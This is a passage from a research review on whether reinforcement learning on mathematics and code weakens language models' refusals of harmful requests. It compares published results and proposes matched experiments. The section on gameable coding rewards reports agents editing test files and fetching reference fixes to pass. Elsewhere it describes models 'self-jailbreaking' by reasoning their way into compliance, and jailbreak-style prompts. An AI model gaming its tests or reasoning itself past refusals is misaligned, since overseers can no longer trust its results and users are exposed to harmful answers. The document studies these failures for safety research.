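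where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction of change in the weights alters the answers to safety prompts. Springer and colleagues found that *F* is concentrated in a few directions. That seems reassuring at first. If 100 directions out of a billion mattered, a random update would put only about a ten-millionth of its squared length into them.

But training updates aren't random, and their direction changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues prove that if the training objective bends the path of the weights towards the sensitive directions, the weights' movement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the safety loss at least as fast as the fourth power. Doubling a short run would then multiply the safety loss by about 16. If the updates point into the sensitive directions from the start, the safety loss grows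 with the square of time, and doubling the run multiplies it by 4. Both results apply only early in training. Checkpoints from one run could distinguish the two cases, because refusals would stay level and then drop suddenly in the first but decline more steadily in the second.

Springer and colleagues call the loss "structurally inevitable", which overstates their result. The theorem applies only if the bending is present, and they say that computing it for real models still takes too much computation to be practical. Their experiments all use supervised fine-tuning, on models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. Training on each of the seven datasets made the models' answers more harmful, including one dataset of 100 random grade-school mathematics problems. A score for how far the weights had moved in sensitive directions largely separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless-looking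 ones. It failed with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only small matrices added to the weights.

Their measure also counts harmless changes in the answers. A reasoning model that writes two pages of deliberation before a firm refusal diverges greatly from a parent that refused in one sentence. A large divergence on safety prompts therefore doesn't show that safety was lost, but it does limit how large the loss can be, and this limit works better than the chi-squared bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any kind of answer can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the worked example this gives 0.38, close to the true change of 0.35. A developer could estimate this limit for any pair of models from their answers to harmful prompts.

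### Three explanations for a loss

In theory, then, changes to shared weights could weaken refusals, but the theory doesn't predict that they will. Cho and colleagues' measurements, which show little change on average, can't explain why some individual models got worse. Proposed explanations are that the model forgets its safety training, that it learns a general habit of answering, or that its longer reasoning produces justifications for complying. All three could be true at once, but each has consequences that the others don't.

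#### Forgetting

Reasoning RL contains no safety examples, so when an update disturbs refusal, no later example corrects it. The best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. Examples chosen at random did roughly as much damage as examples chosen to conflict strongly or weakly with safety training, so the damage can't come entirely from a few unlucky examples.

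A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the ASR with no further training, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for what happened. Guo and colleagues conclude, partly from the models' internal activations, that the models still detect harm but no longer refuse because of it.

If this explanation is right, the loss of safety should depend on how far the weights move and very little on what training rewards. Training on mathematics, code or logic should do similar damage if the weights move equally far. A handful of safety examples should quickly restore refusals, and penalising divergence on harmful prompts during training should preserve them. The model's willingness to say "I don't know" need not change in step with its refusals.

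One result already fits the theory poorly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo 3 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, each in a different domain. In one test, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of the prompts. The rate was 35.1 per cent after training on mathematics, 25.7 after code, 10.3 after instruction following and 55.7 after general tasks. These models had no earlier refusal training to lose, and the versions differ in data and objectives. Still, the 45-point spread suggests that the choice of what to reward can matter a great deal.

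#### A habit of answering

In a typical training set, every problem has an answer, and declining to give one gets a reward of 0. The theorem applies directly here because these are training prompts. Attempting a problem sometimes produces a correct answer and a positive reward, so training should stop the model from declining such problems. It is an open question whether the model would also stop declining other kinds of prompt.

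Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reluctance to say "I don't know" spreads at least somewhat beyond the training problems. They trained four models with verifiable rewards on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a key fact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 30 per cent of these word problems before the training and 8 per cent after it. The models also became less willing to say it about unanswerable factual questions, which had not appeared in training.

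When Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" for those, the same model's refusal rate rose to 85 per cent on the word problems and 99 per cent on the factual questions. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90 to 85 per cent. A small mathematics model's refusal rate barely changed with 10 per cent unanswerable problems, and it needed 30 per cent. The factual test contains only unanswerable questions, so the 99 per cent may partly reflect a model that now declines factual questions whether or not they have answers. Either way, changing the reward on mathematics problems also changed how the model handled factual questions, which were not part of this training.

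Declining for lack of information is different from declining because a request is harmful, and Shi and colleagues did not test harmful requests. *MortalMATH* (2026) comes a little closer. It tests models on mathematics problems sent by users who also describe a life-threatening emergency, and finds that specialised reasoning models often keep solving the problem where more general models respond to the danger. The paper calls this "task inertia" and suggests that verifiable rewards may be the cause, but it compares unrelated models from different developers and acknowledges that it cannot show the cause.

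If a habit of answering causes the safety loss, all forms of declining should become less common, including both justified refusal and over-refusal. The loss should remain when the user switches thinking off. The most distinctive prediction is that rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable mathematics would bring back some refusals of harmful requests, even though the training still contains no safety data. The forgetting explanation predicts no such recovery.

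#### Excuses in the reasoning

A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to talk itself into answering a harmful request, for example by deciding that the user must be a student or a security researcher. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model gets around its own refusal training without being tricked by the user. They attribute it to two changes after reasoning training: the model is more compliant, and its estimate of the harm in a request falls as it reasons. The increased compliance resembles the habit of answering, so even their account combines two explanations.

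Unlike the other explanations, the excuses explanation depends on the trace. If it is correct, refusals should return to roughly the parent model's level when thinking is switched off. When thinking is on, a justification should appear in the trace before the harmful answer, and removing that justification should change the answer.

Latif and colleagues compared the two modes in four sizes of Qwen3 with the weights held fixed. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size:

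| Model size (weights) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The reasoning trace adds risk, but most of the unsafe answers also occur without it. The comparison leaves out the parent model, so it cannot show whether training had already raised the rate of unsafe answers with thinking off.

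Evidence on whether harmful reasoning ends in harmful answers is mixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that current reasoning models seldom explore unsafe lines of thought, and that when their reasoning does turn harmful, the final answer usually does too. But in Jiang and colleagues' figures for R1 and models distilled from it, 39 per cent of the unsafe traces on StrongREJECT prompts ended in a safe answer. Even when a harmful answer follows a harmful trace, the trace may not have caused it, since a model already inclined to comply would also plan how to do so. Only an experiment that edits the trace can show whether a model's excuse for complying causes it to comply.

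| Explanation | Refusals with thinking off | "I don't know" and over-refusal | What should restore refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Fall | No fixed direction | A few safety examples |
| Habit of answering | Fall | Both fall | Rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable problems |
| Excuses | Stay near the parent's level | Little change with thinking off | Skipping the trace or removing the justification |

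One experiment could test all three explanations by training two copies of an instruct model with reasoning RL, one on ordinary mathematics and the other on mathematics with a tenth of the problems unanswerable. Both would then answer the same harmful and harmless prompts with thinking on and off. If including unanswerable problems preserved refusals of harmful prompts, forgetting could not be the main cause of their loss. If refusals were lost only with thinking on, neither forgetting nor a habit of answering would explain it.

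## Refusal before, during and after math and code reinforcement learning

Cho and colleagues tested whether reasoning RL weakens refusals by sending harmful requests to six models trained with it and to the model each was trained from. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after training, and they conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning keeps safety intact. But the fall comes entirely from two runs that started from a mathematics model with little refusal behaviour. In each of the other four runs, the share of harmful answers rose slightly.

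### Six training runs and two judges

All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Cho and colleagues trained three of the RL models. They took two from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public project whose training recipe they also followed, and one from CodeR1, which trains models on programming problems. Five of the six runs trained on mathematics and one on code. Five runs used GRPO, and one used REINFORCE++, a different algorithm for the same objective. For comparison, they tested OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other developers had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by reasoning SFT.

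The 1,418 harmful requests come from five sets: 1,000 from BeaverTails, 178 hate-speech instructions, 100 instructions that could lead to physical injury, 100 harmful questions from an older safety dataset, and 40 prompts on polarising topics such as immigration. A small language model scored every reply for harm from 0 to 4, and the HarmBench classifier gave each reply a yes-or-no verdict, which was used to calculate the ASR.

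Cho and colleagues compared the verdicts on the parent's and the trained model's replies to each prompt, then averaged the differences. After reasoning RL, the ASR fell by 3.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). The harm score changed by −0.019, with an interval that includes zero. After reasoning SFT, the ASR rose by 24.75 points and the harm score by 0.83.

| Parent | Training | ASR on BeaverTails before | ASR on BeaverTails after | Change over all five sets (points) |
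|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL on math, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on math, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on math, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
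| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

The last column weights each set by its number of prompts. It averages −3.3 over the six RL rows and +24.8 over the two SFT rows, both within a tenth of a point of the published figures.

### What the average hides

The two runs from the mathematics model lowered the ASR by an average of 14.6 points. The other four raised it by an average of 2.4 points, and the three of those that started from an instruct model raised it by an average of 2.3. A developer who adds reasoning RL to a working chat model starts from something like the instruct models, so the average over all six runs, which is a decrease, is a poor guide to that case.

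The 32-billion-parameter instruct model shows the clearest loss of safety. After training, its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that it answered harmfully, rose by 5.8 percentage points on BeaverTails. Chance in the choice of prompts could account for about 3 of those points. The harm score from the other judge also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. Both measures rose for the 7-billion-parameter instruct model trained on mathematics, but the 2.8-point increase in ASR is small enough to be chance. For the version trained on code, ASR hardly changed, while the harm score fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

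On the other four sets, the 32-billion-parameter model's ASR changed little after training. It stayed at 6.7 per cent on hate speech, fell from 16 to 14 per cent on physical safety, rose from 10 to 12 per cent on harmful questions, and fell from two harmful replies in 40 to one on polarising topics. These sets are too small to contradict the BeaverTails result. With 100 prompts, two models can differ by about 9 points through chance alone, so a real rise of 6 points could easily go undetected.

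The mathematics model may also have improved less than the drop in its ASR suggests. ASR fell by 10.0 points in one run and 24.6 in the other, but the harm score barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.86 and 2.76. The HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short replies as successful attacks, so ASR may have fallen because the trained model still tried to comply but wrote less detailed or less coherent answers, not because it learned to refuse.

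The parent of the REINFORCE++ model is also in some doubt. Cho and colleagues name the mathematics model as its parent in their list of models, but place it under the 7-billion-parameter instruct model in their reasoning results. If the instruct model were the parent, the fall of 24.6 points on BeaverTails would become a rise of 23.7. The mathematics model is much more likely to be the parent, because the REINFORCE++ model solves 66.2 per cent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 65.6 per cent for the mathematics model and 91.4 per cent for the instruct model.

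The confidence interval around the average is narrow because it reflects some 8,500 pairs of replies, but a developer who wants to predict the next training run has a sample of only six runs from four parents. The statistical test is also one-sided and checks only for an average rise in harm, so the p-value of 1.000 for the ASR means that there is no sign of such a rise. A modest rise for some parents and a large fall for another would produce the same p-value.

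The fairest comparison between reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the same 32-billion-parameter instruct model. Over all five sets, its attack success rate (ASR) rose by 4.0 points after reasoning RL and by 15.2 and 34.3 points after the two kinds of reasoning SFT. RL harmed safety much less, but the model also learned much less from it.

### How little the models learned

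Cho and colleagues stopped their training runs early, and they report the hardware, dataset and KL coefficient but not the number of steps. Reasoning test scores suggest that the runs were small. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 81.6 per cent of the MATH500 competition problems before reinforcement learning and 82.2 per cent after. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent, which is one more problem out of 30. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model solved two more AIME problems but lost a point on each of the easier tests. By contrast, the two models made by reasoning SFT scored 60.0 and 53.3 per cent on the AIME, and R1-Zero gained more than 60 points in its much longer run.

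It is also unclear which problems the models trained on. Cho and colleagues name GSM8K as the training set in the main text, but in the appendix they name MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The 32-billion-parameter model already answered 95.5 per cent of the GSM8K test correctly, so most of its groups of GSM8K answers would have been all correct and taught it nothing. Training on MATH would have given it more to learn and would probably have changed its weights more.

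The two SimpleRL-Zoo models did improve a great deal on MATH500, from 64.6 to 78.2 per cent for the one trained from the base model and from 63.6 to 80.2 per cent for the one trained from the mathematics model, but neither parent had much refusal behaviour to lose. So none of the mathematics runs both started from a model that reliably refused and greatly improved its reasoning, which is the combination that matters most for large-scale reasoning RL. The 32-billion-parameter run, whose parent came closest to being safe, also showed the clearest loss of refusal.

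The test used plain text without Qwen's chat template, which may also hide part of the loss. Cho and colleagues checked some of their settings on the trained 32-billion-parameter model. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes token choices more random, did not increase the model's harm scores, but removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" did change them.

### Starting from a base model

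A base model has had no refusal training for reasoning RL to erase, and the evidence suggests that it learns few or no refusals from RL on math.

For the base model that Cho and colleagues tested, the attack success rate on BeaverTails rose by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. After training, the base model was about as good at competition mathematics as the instruct model of the same size that had also gone through reasoning RL (78.2 against 76.2 per cent on MATH500). But it gave harmful answers to 28.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 17.1 per cent for the instruct model. Training changed both models' safety by similarly small amounts, so comparing each model before and after training doesn't show that the base model ended up much less safe than the instruct model.

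Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a closer look because the institute released models from each stage of training. Its RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report, that training lasted 2,000 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or about half a million answers in all.

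Latif and colleagues tested these models on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench (436 prompts), the source of the figures quoted earlier for these models, and AILuminate (1,200 prompts). A Claude model judged the final answers. Mathematics training appeared to make the model a little safer on SORRY-Bench but a little less safe on AILuminate, where the trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.2 per cent of the prompts, against 35.4 per cent for the base model. With this many prompts, chance can produce differences of up to about 4 points, so the two results together suggest no real change. Code training lowered the rate of unsafe answers on both sets, though only to 32.8 per cent on AILuminate. Training on instruction following lowered it much further, to 13.9 per cent on AILuminate.

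Latif and colleagues gave the base model the requests as plain text to continue but used chat templates for the other models, so part of any difference from the base model may come from the format.

Ordinary fine-tuning with safety examples reduces unsafe answers far more than training on mathematics or code does. The institute made two other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: Instruct, a chat model, and Think, which writes a reasoning trace before answering. Think's supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples, roughly 90,000 of them from safety datasets. Both versions then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues found at each stage.

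| Stage | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| After RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement in both versions. Think was trained on reasoning and safety examples in the same SFT stage, so its results don't show how reasoning SFT affects a model that already refuses.

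### Refusals along a single run

The best way to see whether reinforcement learning gradually reduces refusals would be to test the same model every few hundred steps of one run. No such study of a run on mathematics and code alone seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from the Olmo 3 models, whose refusals were measured before and after the RL stage and, in one case, at a point in between.

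The institute extended the rewards in this stage beyond mathematics and code, and the training data also cover instruction following and general conversation, so the stage is not pure reasoning RL. A reward on conversation could directly favour or discourage refusals. The objective also has no KL penalty, at least for the 7-billion-parameter models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of these models.

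The 32-billion-parameter Think model gives the longest view. The institute first released it after 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. *Olmo 3* gives safety results for both and for the model before reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Before RL | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests refused | 69.7% | 73.5% | 89.7% |
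| WildJailbreak requests refused | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks refused | 15.6% | 20.2% | 54.7% |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak style answered | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Score on the 2024 AIME | 76.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% |

"Do anything now" jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules. Refusals rose as training went on, mostly after step 750. The model also became somewhat more cautious with harmless requests. Steady forgetting would have produced the opposite result, and a growing habit of answering everything doesn't fit either.

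The rewards for conversation or instruction following may have caused the rise, or the model may have become better at recognising disguised requests as it learned to reason. Three points from one run can't separate these explanations or establish that reasoning RL improves safety in general. But they do show that more than 2,000 steps of mostly capability-driven reinforcement learning does not always erode refusals.

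Results for the 7-billion-parameter models are more mixed. Over 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the Think model's refusals rose from 72.7 to 75.4 per cent on HarmBench and from 27.5 to 39.0 per cent on the harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The Instruct model refused far more often at the start of its 450 steps. Its refusals stayed at about 95 per cent on plain HarmBench requests, but fell from 82.9 to 75.2 per cent on "Do anything now" jailbreaks and from 72.5 to 69.1 per cent on WildJailbreak. The models' different starting levels could explain the contrast, but so could the different training data and lengths of the two runs.

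Latif and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made Think safer. Its share of unsafe answers fell by 4.6 points on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 on AILuminate between the DPO and RL stages. Instruct's share fell by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 0.9 on AILuminate. The Instruct changes may be noise, since two runs of the same Instruct checkpoint under the same settings differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate.

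In their results on AILuminate, the share of unsafe answers from Instruct rose from 4.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8 per cent in the finished model. Of that 5.0-point increase, 4.1 points appeared during DPO, before reinforcement learning began, so comparing only those two models would wrongly attribute most of the increase to reinforcement learning.

The institute also trained longer versions of the RL-Zero mathematics and code models, under the name Olmo 3.1. Comparing them with the shorter versions would show whether more reinforcement learning on one subject changes how the model answers harmful requests. But these models start from a base model, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning erodes refusal training. Testing that would need a long run on mathematics or code, starting from an instruct model with public checkpoints.

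### When the coding reward can be gamed

The safety guarantee in Cho and colleagues' theorem holds only if safe responses are as likely to earn the reward as unsafe ones. Coding rewards can break this condition. When the reward depends on passing unit tests, a model that passes them without solving the problem earns the same reward as one that solves it.

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a software project, have many opportunities to cheat during training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training these agents and reports how often they cheated before defences were added. The agents edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4 per cent of cases. They read the project's version history, where the original fix may be recorded, in 4.6 to 20.5 per cent, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9 per cent. To prevent this, the system hides the tests until grading, undoes any edits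 to test files, removes the version history while the agent works and blocks its network access.

These figures show that cheating is common when the environment allows it, but not whether an agent that learns to cheat also refuses fewer harmful requests. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL reported misalignment beyond the hacking itself. If such misalignment also affects refusals, reinforcement learning on code with tests that can be gamed would be riskier than reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a simple answer checker leaves less room to cheat. The one code-trained model that Cho and colleagues tested showed almost no change in ASR, but this is weak evidence against that risk because they did not measure how often the model had gamed its tests.

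In the extreme case, training rewards harmful answers directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Before this training, the model complied with none of the plain StrongREJECT requests and gave harmful answers to 8.1 per cent of the rewritten ones. The training took only 60 steps, or about 61,000 sampled answers. Harmful answers then increased most for requests rewritten as mathematics, somewhat for requests rewritten as code, and barely for the three other forms tested. The training data also included plain versions of the same requests, so the reward may have helped to keep the effect narrow.

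Ordinary reasoning RL never rewards harmful answers, but it does reward the model for answering anything that looks like a math or coding problem. If this habit of answering weakens refusals at all, the effect is most likely to appear on harmful requests written as math or coding problems. None of the five prompt sets that Cho and colleagues used is designed to test such requests.

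## Does reinforcement learning forget refusal less than supervised fine-tuning?

Cho and colleagues compared models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter parent and found that harmful answers rose by 4 points after reasoning RL, and by 15 and 34 points after two kinds of reasoning SFT. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, while SFT trains it to imitate text it might never have produced. Two studies from 2025 support this explanation for general skills such as factual knowledge and programming, but neither reports refusals separately.

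### Learning from one's own text

Suppose that a model answers a problem in one of three ways: a short correct solution with probability 0.3, a long correct one with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The smallest change that makes the model always right is to drop the wrong solution and keep the other two in their old proportion, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers produces exactly this distribution, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove. Call the starting distribution *p*, the share of its answers that are correct *S*, and the filtered distribution *q\**. For any distribution *q* that contains only correct answers,

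$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\log\frac{1}{S}$$

Here *S* is 0.4, so every perfect solver must be at least log 2.5, or 0.92, away from the starting model. Training on a teacher that always writes the long solution would move the model 2.30 away. If the starting model wrote the teacher's solution only once in a thousand attempts, the distance would be 6.9.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the model closest to the starting model among those that solve the task perfectly, even without a KL penalty. Their proof assumes that any mixture of two possible models is also a possible model, which is not generally true of neural networks. The proof also measures distance only on the training task, so a model could stay close to the starting model on mathematics and still change its replies to harmful requests.

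### Two experiments on forgetting

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They used the same prompts for SFT and for GRPO, which had a binary reward and no KL penalty. Because a single setting could favour one method, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models improved on the new task with almost no change on the benchmarks. The SFT models also improved, but their benchmark scores fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small improvement came with a sharp drop.

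They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a small network that classifies images of digits as odd or even. The KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained much less. Even a distance that counts changes in sensitive directions more heavily, similar to Springer and colleagues' measure, explained only 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

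On this account, the training algorithm itself has little effect on forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the labels closest to the model's existing output distribution, the model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop over five other test sets, in percentage points, for the two largest of the four models.

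| Parent | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
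| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT in all six cases, and in three of them it also learned more. But Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52 across their two smaller models, or about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Divergence separated GRPO from SFT well, but it did not reliably rank different kinds of SFT.

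### A case where reinforcement learning did forget

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that prolonged training with verifiable rewards can erode general skills when nothing regularizes it, but the loss they measured was narrower than this suggests. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on reasoning problems without a KL penalty, its scores fell on two of nine benchmarks. It dropped from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, a test of locating objects in images, and from 39.5 to 38.6 on a text-recognition test. The other seven scores rose, including those on a general test of image understanding (71.8 to 77.8) and a set of questions that blind people had asked about their photographs (50.8 to 62.5).

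These results show that a model can lose some skills even when it learns from its own text. They don't contradict the two earlier studies, because Phan and colleagues did not train an SFT model on the same problems for comparison. The skill that suffered most was locating objects, where long reasoning seems to be of little use. When they rewarded the model for thinking before locating objects, it soon cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to almost none. A habit of long reasoning may have spread from reasoning problems to a task it didn't suit, and something similar could happen with harmful requests.

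Mixing general tasks into the training brought the LISA score back to 65.2. Adding a KL penalty as well left it at 65.1 and lowered a reasoning score from 31.9 to 29.6. No run used the penalty without the mixed-in tasks, so these results don't show whether the penalty alone would have prevented the loss.

### What carries over to refusal

Good scores on general skills are weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests, because refusal can be much easier to lose than those skills. In Guo and colleagues' SFT experiments, training on a hundred harmless examples could undo most refusals with a small loss in accuracy. A model could therefore score well on all six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used and still have lost most of its refusals.

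Two of the five other test sets that Chen and colleagues used, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, concern harmful requests, but the published drop is an average over all five. An average near zero makes a large loss of safety unlikely. If both safety scores had fallen by 10 points, the other three scores would have had to rise by nearly 7 points each to keep the average at zero. A fall of 3 points on both would need a rise of only 2 points on each of the others, which is quite plausible. Cho and colleagues measured safety losses of about 3 points after reasoning RL on instruct models. For the Llama model trained on instruction following, the average drop of 3.4 points could come from a fall of 8.5 points on each safety set, if the other three stayed level.

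The SFT results are hard to interpret for a different reason. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. After GRPO it was 42.0 per cent. A model this damaged might answer a request for a poison with an equation, which a judge would score as harmless, so the attack success rate could fall because the model had stopped working.

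### Four differences between the training runs

In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, at least four differences between the SFT and RL models could explain why RL did less harm. The SFT models learned from another model's reasoning traces, on different data and for different lengths of training from the RL models. The two SFT models were also trained differently from each other, and ended 19 points apart in harmful answers, more than the 11 points between the less harmful one and the RL model.

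**On-policy data** is the best-supported explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets general skills less than SFT. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones trained on the model's own answers, while SFT and a preference method called SimPO trained on answers from outside. The two on-policy methods forgot less, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers.

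To limit forgetting, though, the model's text apparently has to be fresh. Chen and colleagues tested Self-SFT, which samples five answers per prompt from the starting model and trains on the correct ones. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned MMLU this way, its other scores fell by an average of 34.6 points, more than the 28.9 points lost by imitating the larger model. The divergence was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO. By the formula above, Self-SFT should forget very little, because its target is the closest perfect solver. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the model fitted the exact wording of a few fixed answers, whereas the formula concerns the whole distribution they came from. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

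Training on freshly sampled text can also damage a model if the reward is meaningless. In *Is it RL or Data*, Chaudhry (2026) ran GRPO on counting problems with random rewards, and accuracy on the trained task fell from 67.3 to 47.7 per cent. This was a single run on a base model, and it measured loss of the trained skill rather than of refusal, but it shows that a model can change a lot when trained only on its own outputs.

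**The KL penalty** is the weakest candidate explanation for why reinforcement learning might forget less. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, and the trade-off was about the same except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without any penalty. Cho and colleagues used coefficients 50 to 500 times smaller than 0.05, so the penalty probably did little to preserve refusals in their runs.

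Reasoning SFT trains a model to begin its responses with long deliberation in the style of another model. Chen and colleagues observed forgetting with SFT data from an ordinary instruct model, so forgetting doesn't require long traces. Their experiments can't show whether long traces damage refusals further, for instance by teaching a model to start working on every request at the point where it used to start declining.

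Chen and colleagues sampled roughly 100,000 to 130,000 answers in each GRPO run, about a fortieth to a fiftieth of the number used for R1-Zero. The formula above suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning could shrink with harder problems. Whatever the training method, a model that solves a problem in 40 per cent of attempts must move by at least 0.92 to become reliable on it, while a model that solves it once in a hundred attempts must move by at least 4.6. In a simulation with bell curves in place of a language model, Chen and colleagues found that training with the reinforcement learning objective also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from what the model already did.

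The least fair part of the safety comparison is that the RL model gained only 3.3 points on the AIME, or one problem, while the SFT models gained 40 or more. Per point gained, RL reduced safety more than either kind of SFT, though a one-problem gain is far too small to make that ratio reliable. With so small a gain, RL's smaller safety loss also doesn't prove that it is the safer method.

### The matched experiment

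An experiment that separated these causes would start from one instruct model that refuses reliably and train several copies on the same mathematics problems.

| Comparison | Cause it isolates | Result so far for general skills |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers sampled once from the parent, against answers resampled throughout training | On-policy data | Resampling forgets much less (Chen and colleagues) |
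| GRPO with and without a KL penalty | KL penalty | Usually little difference (Chen and colleagues) |
| SFT on a teacher's long traces, against the same solutions rewritten in the parent's style | Trace style | Not tested in these studies |
| Short and long runs of each method, with checkpoints compared at equal accuracy | Amount of training | RL retains more at small scale (Shenfeld and colleagues) |

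Refusal needs to be compared at equal accuracy because two methods can learn different amounts from the same data. Chaudhry compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers, using the same prompts, answer checker and length limit for both. On the main set of problems, GRPO reached 77.8 per cent accuracy, while SFT reached 66.9, no better than the base model. Resampling the SFT data over three rounds closed about 30 per cent of the gap. If the starting model had been an instruct model, testing refusals after those runs would have compared a model that had learned something with one that had barely improved.

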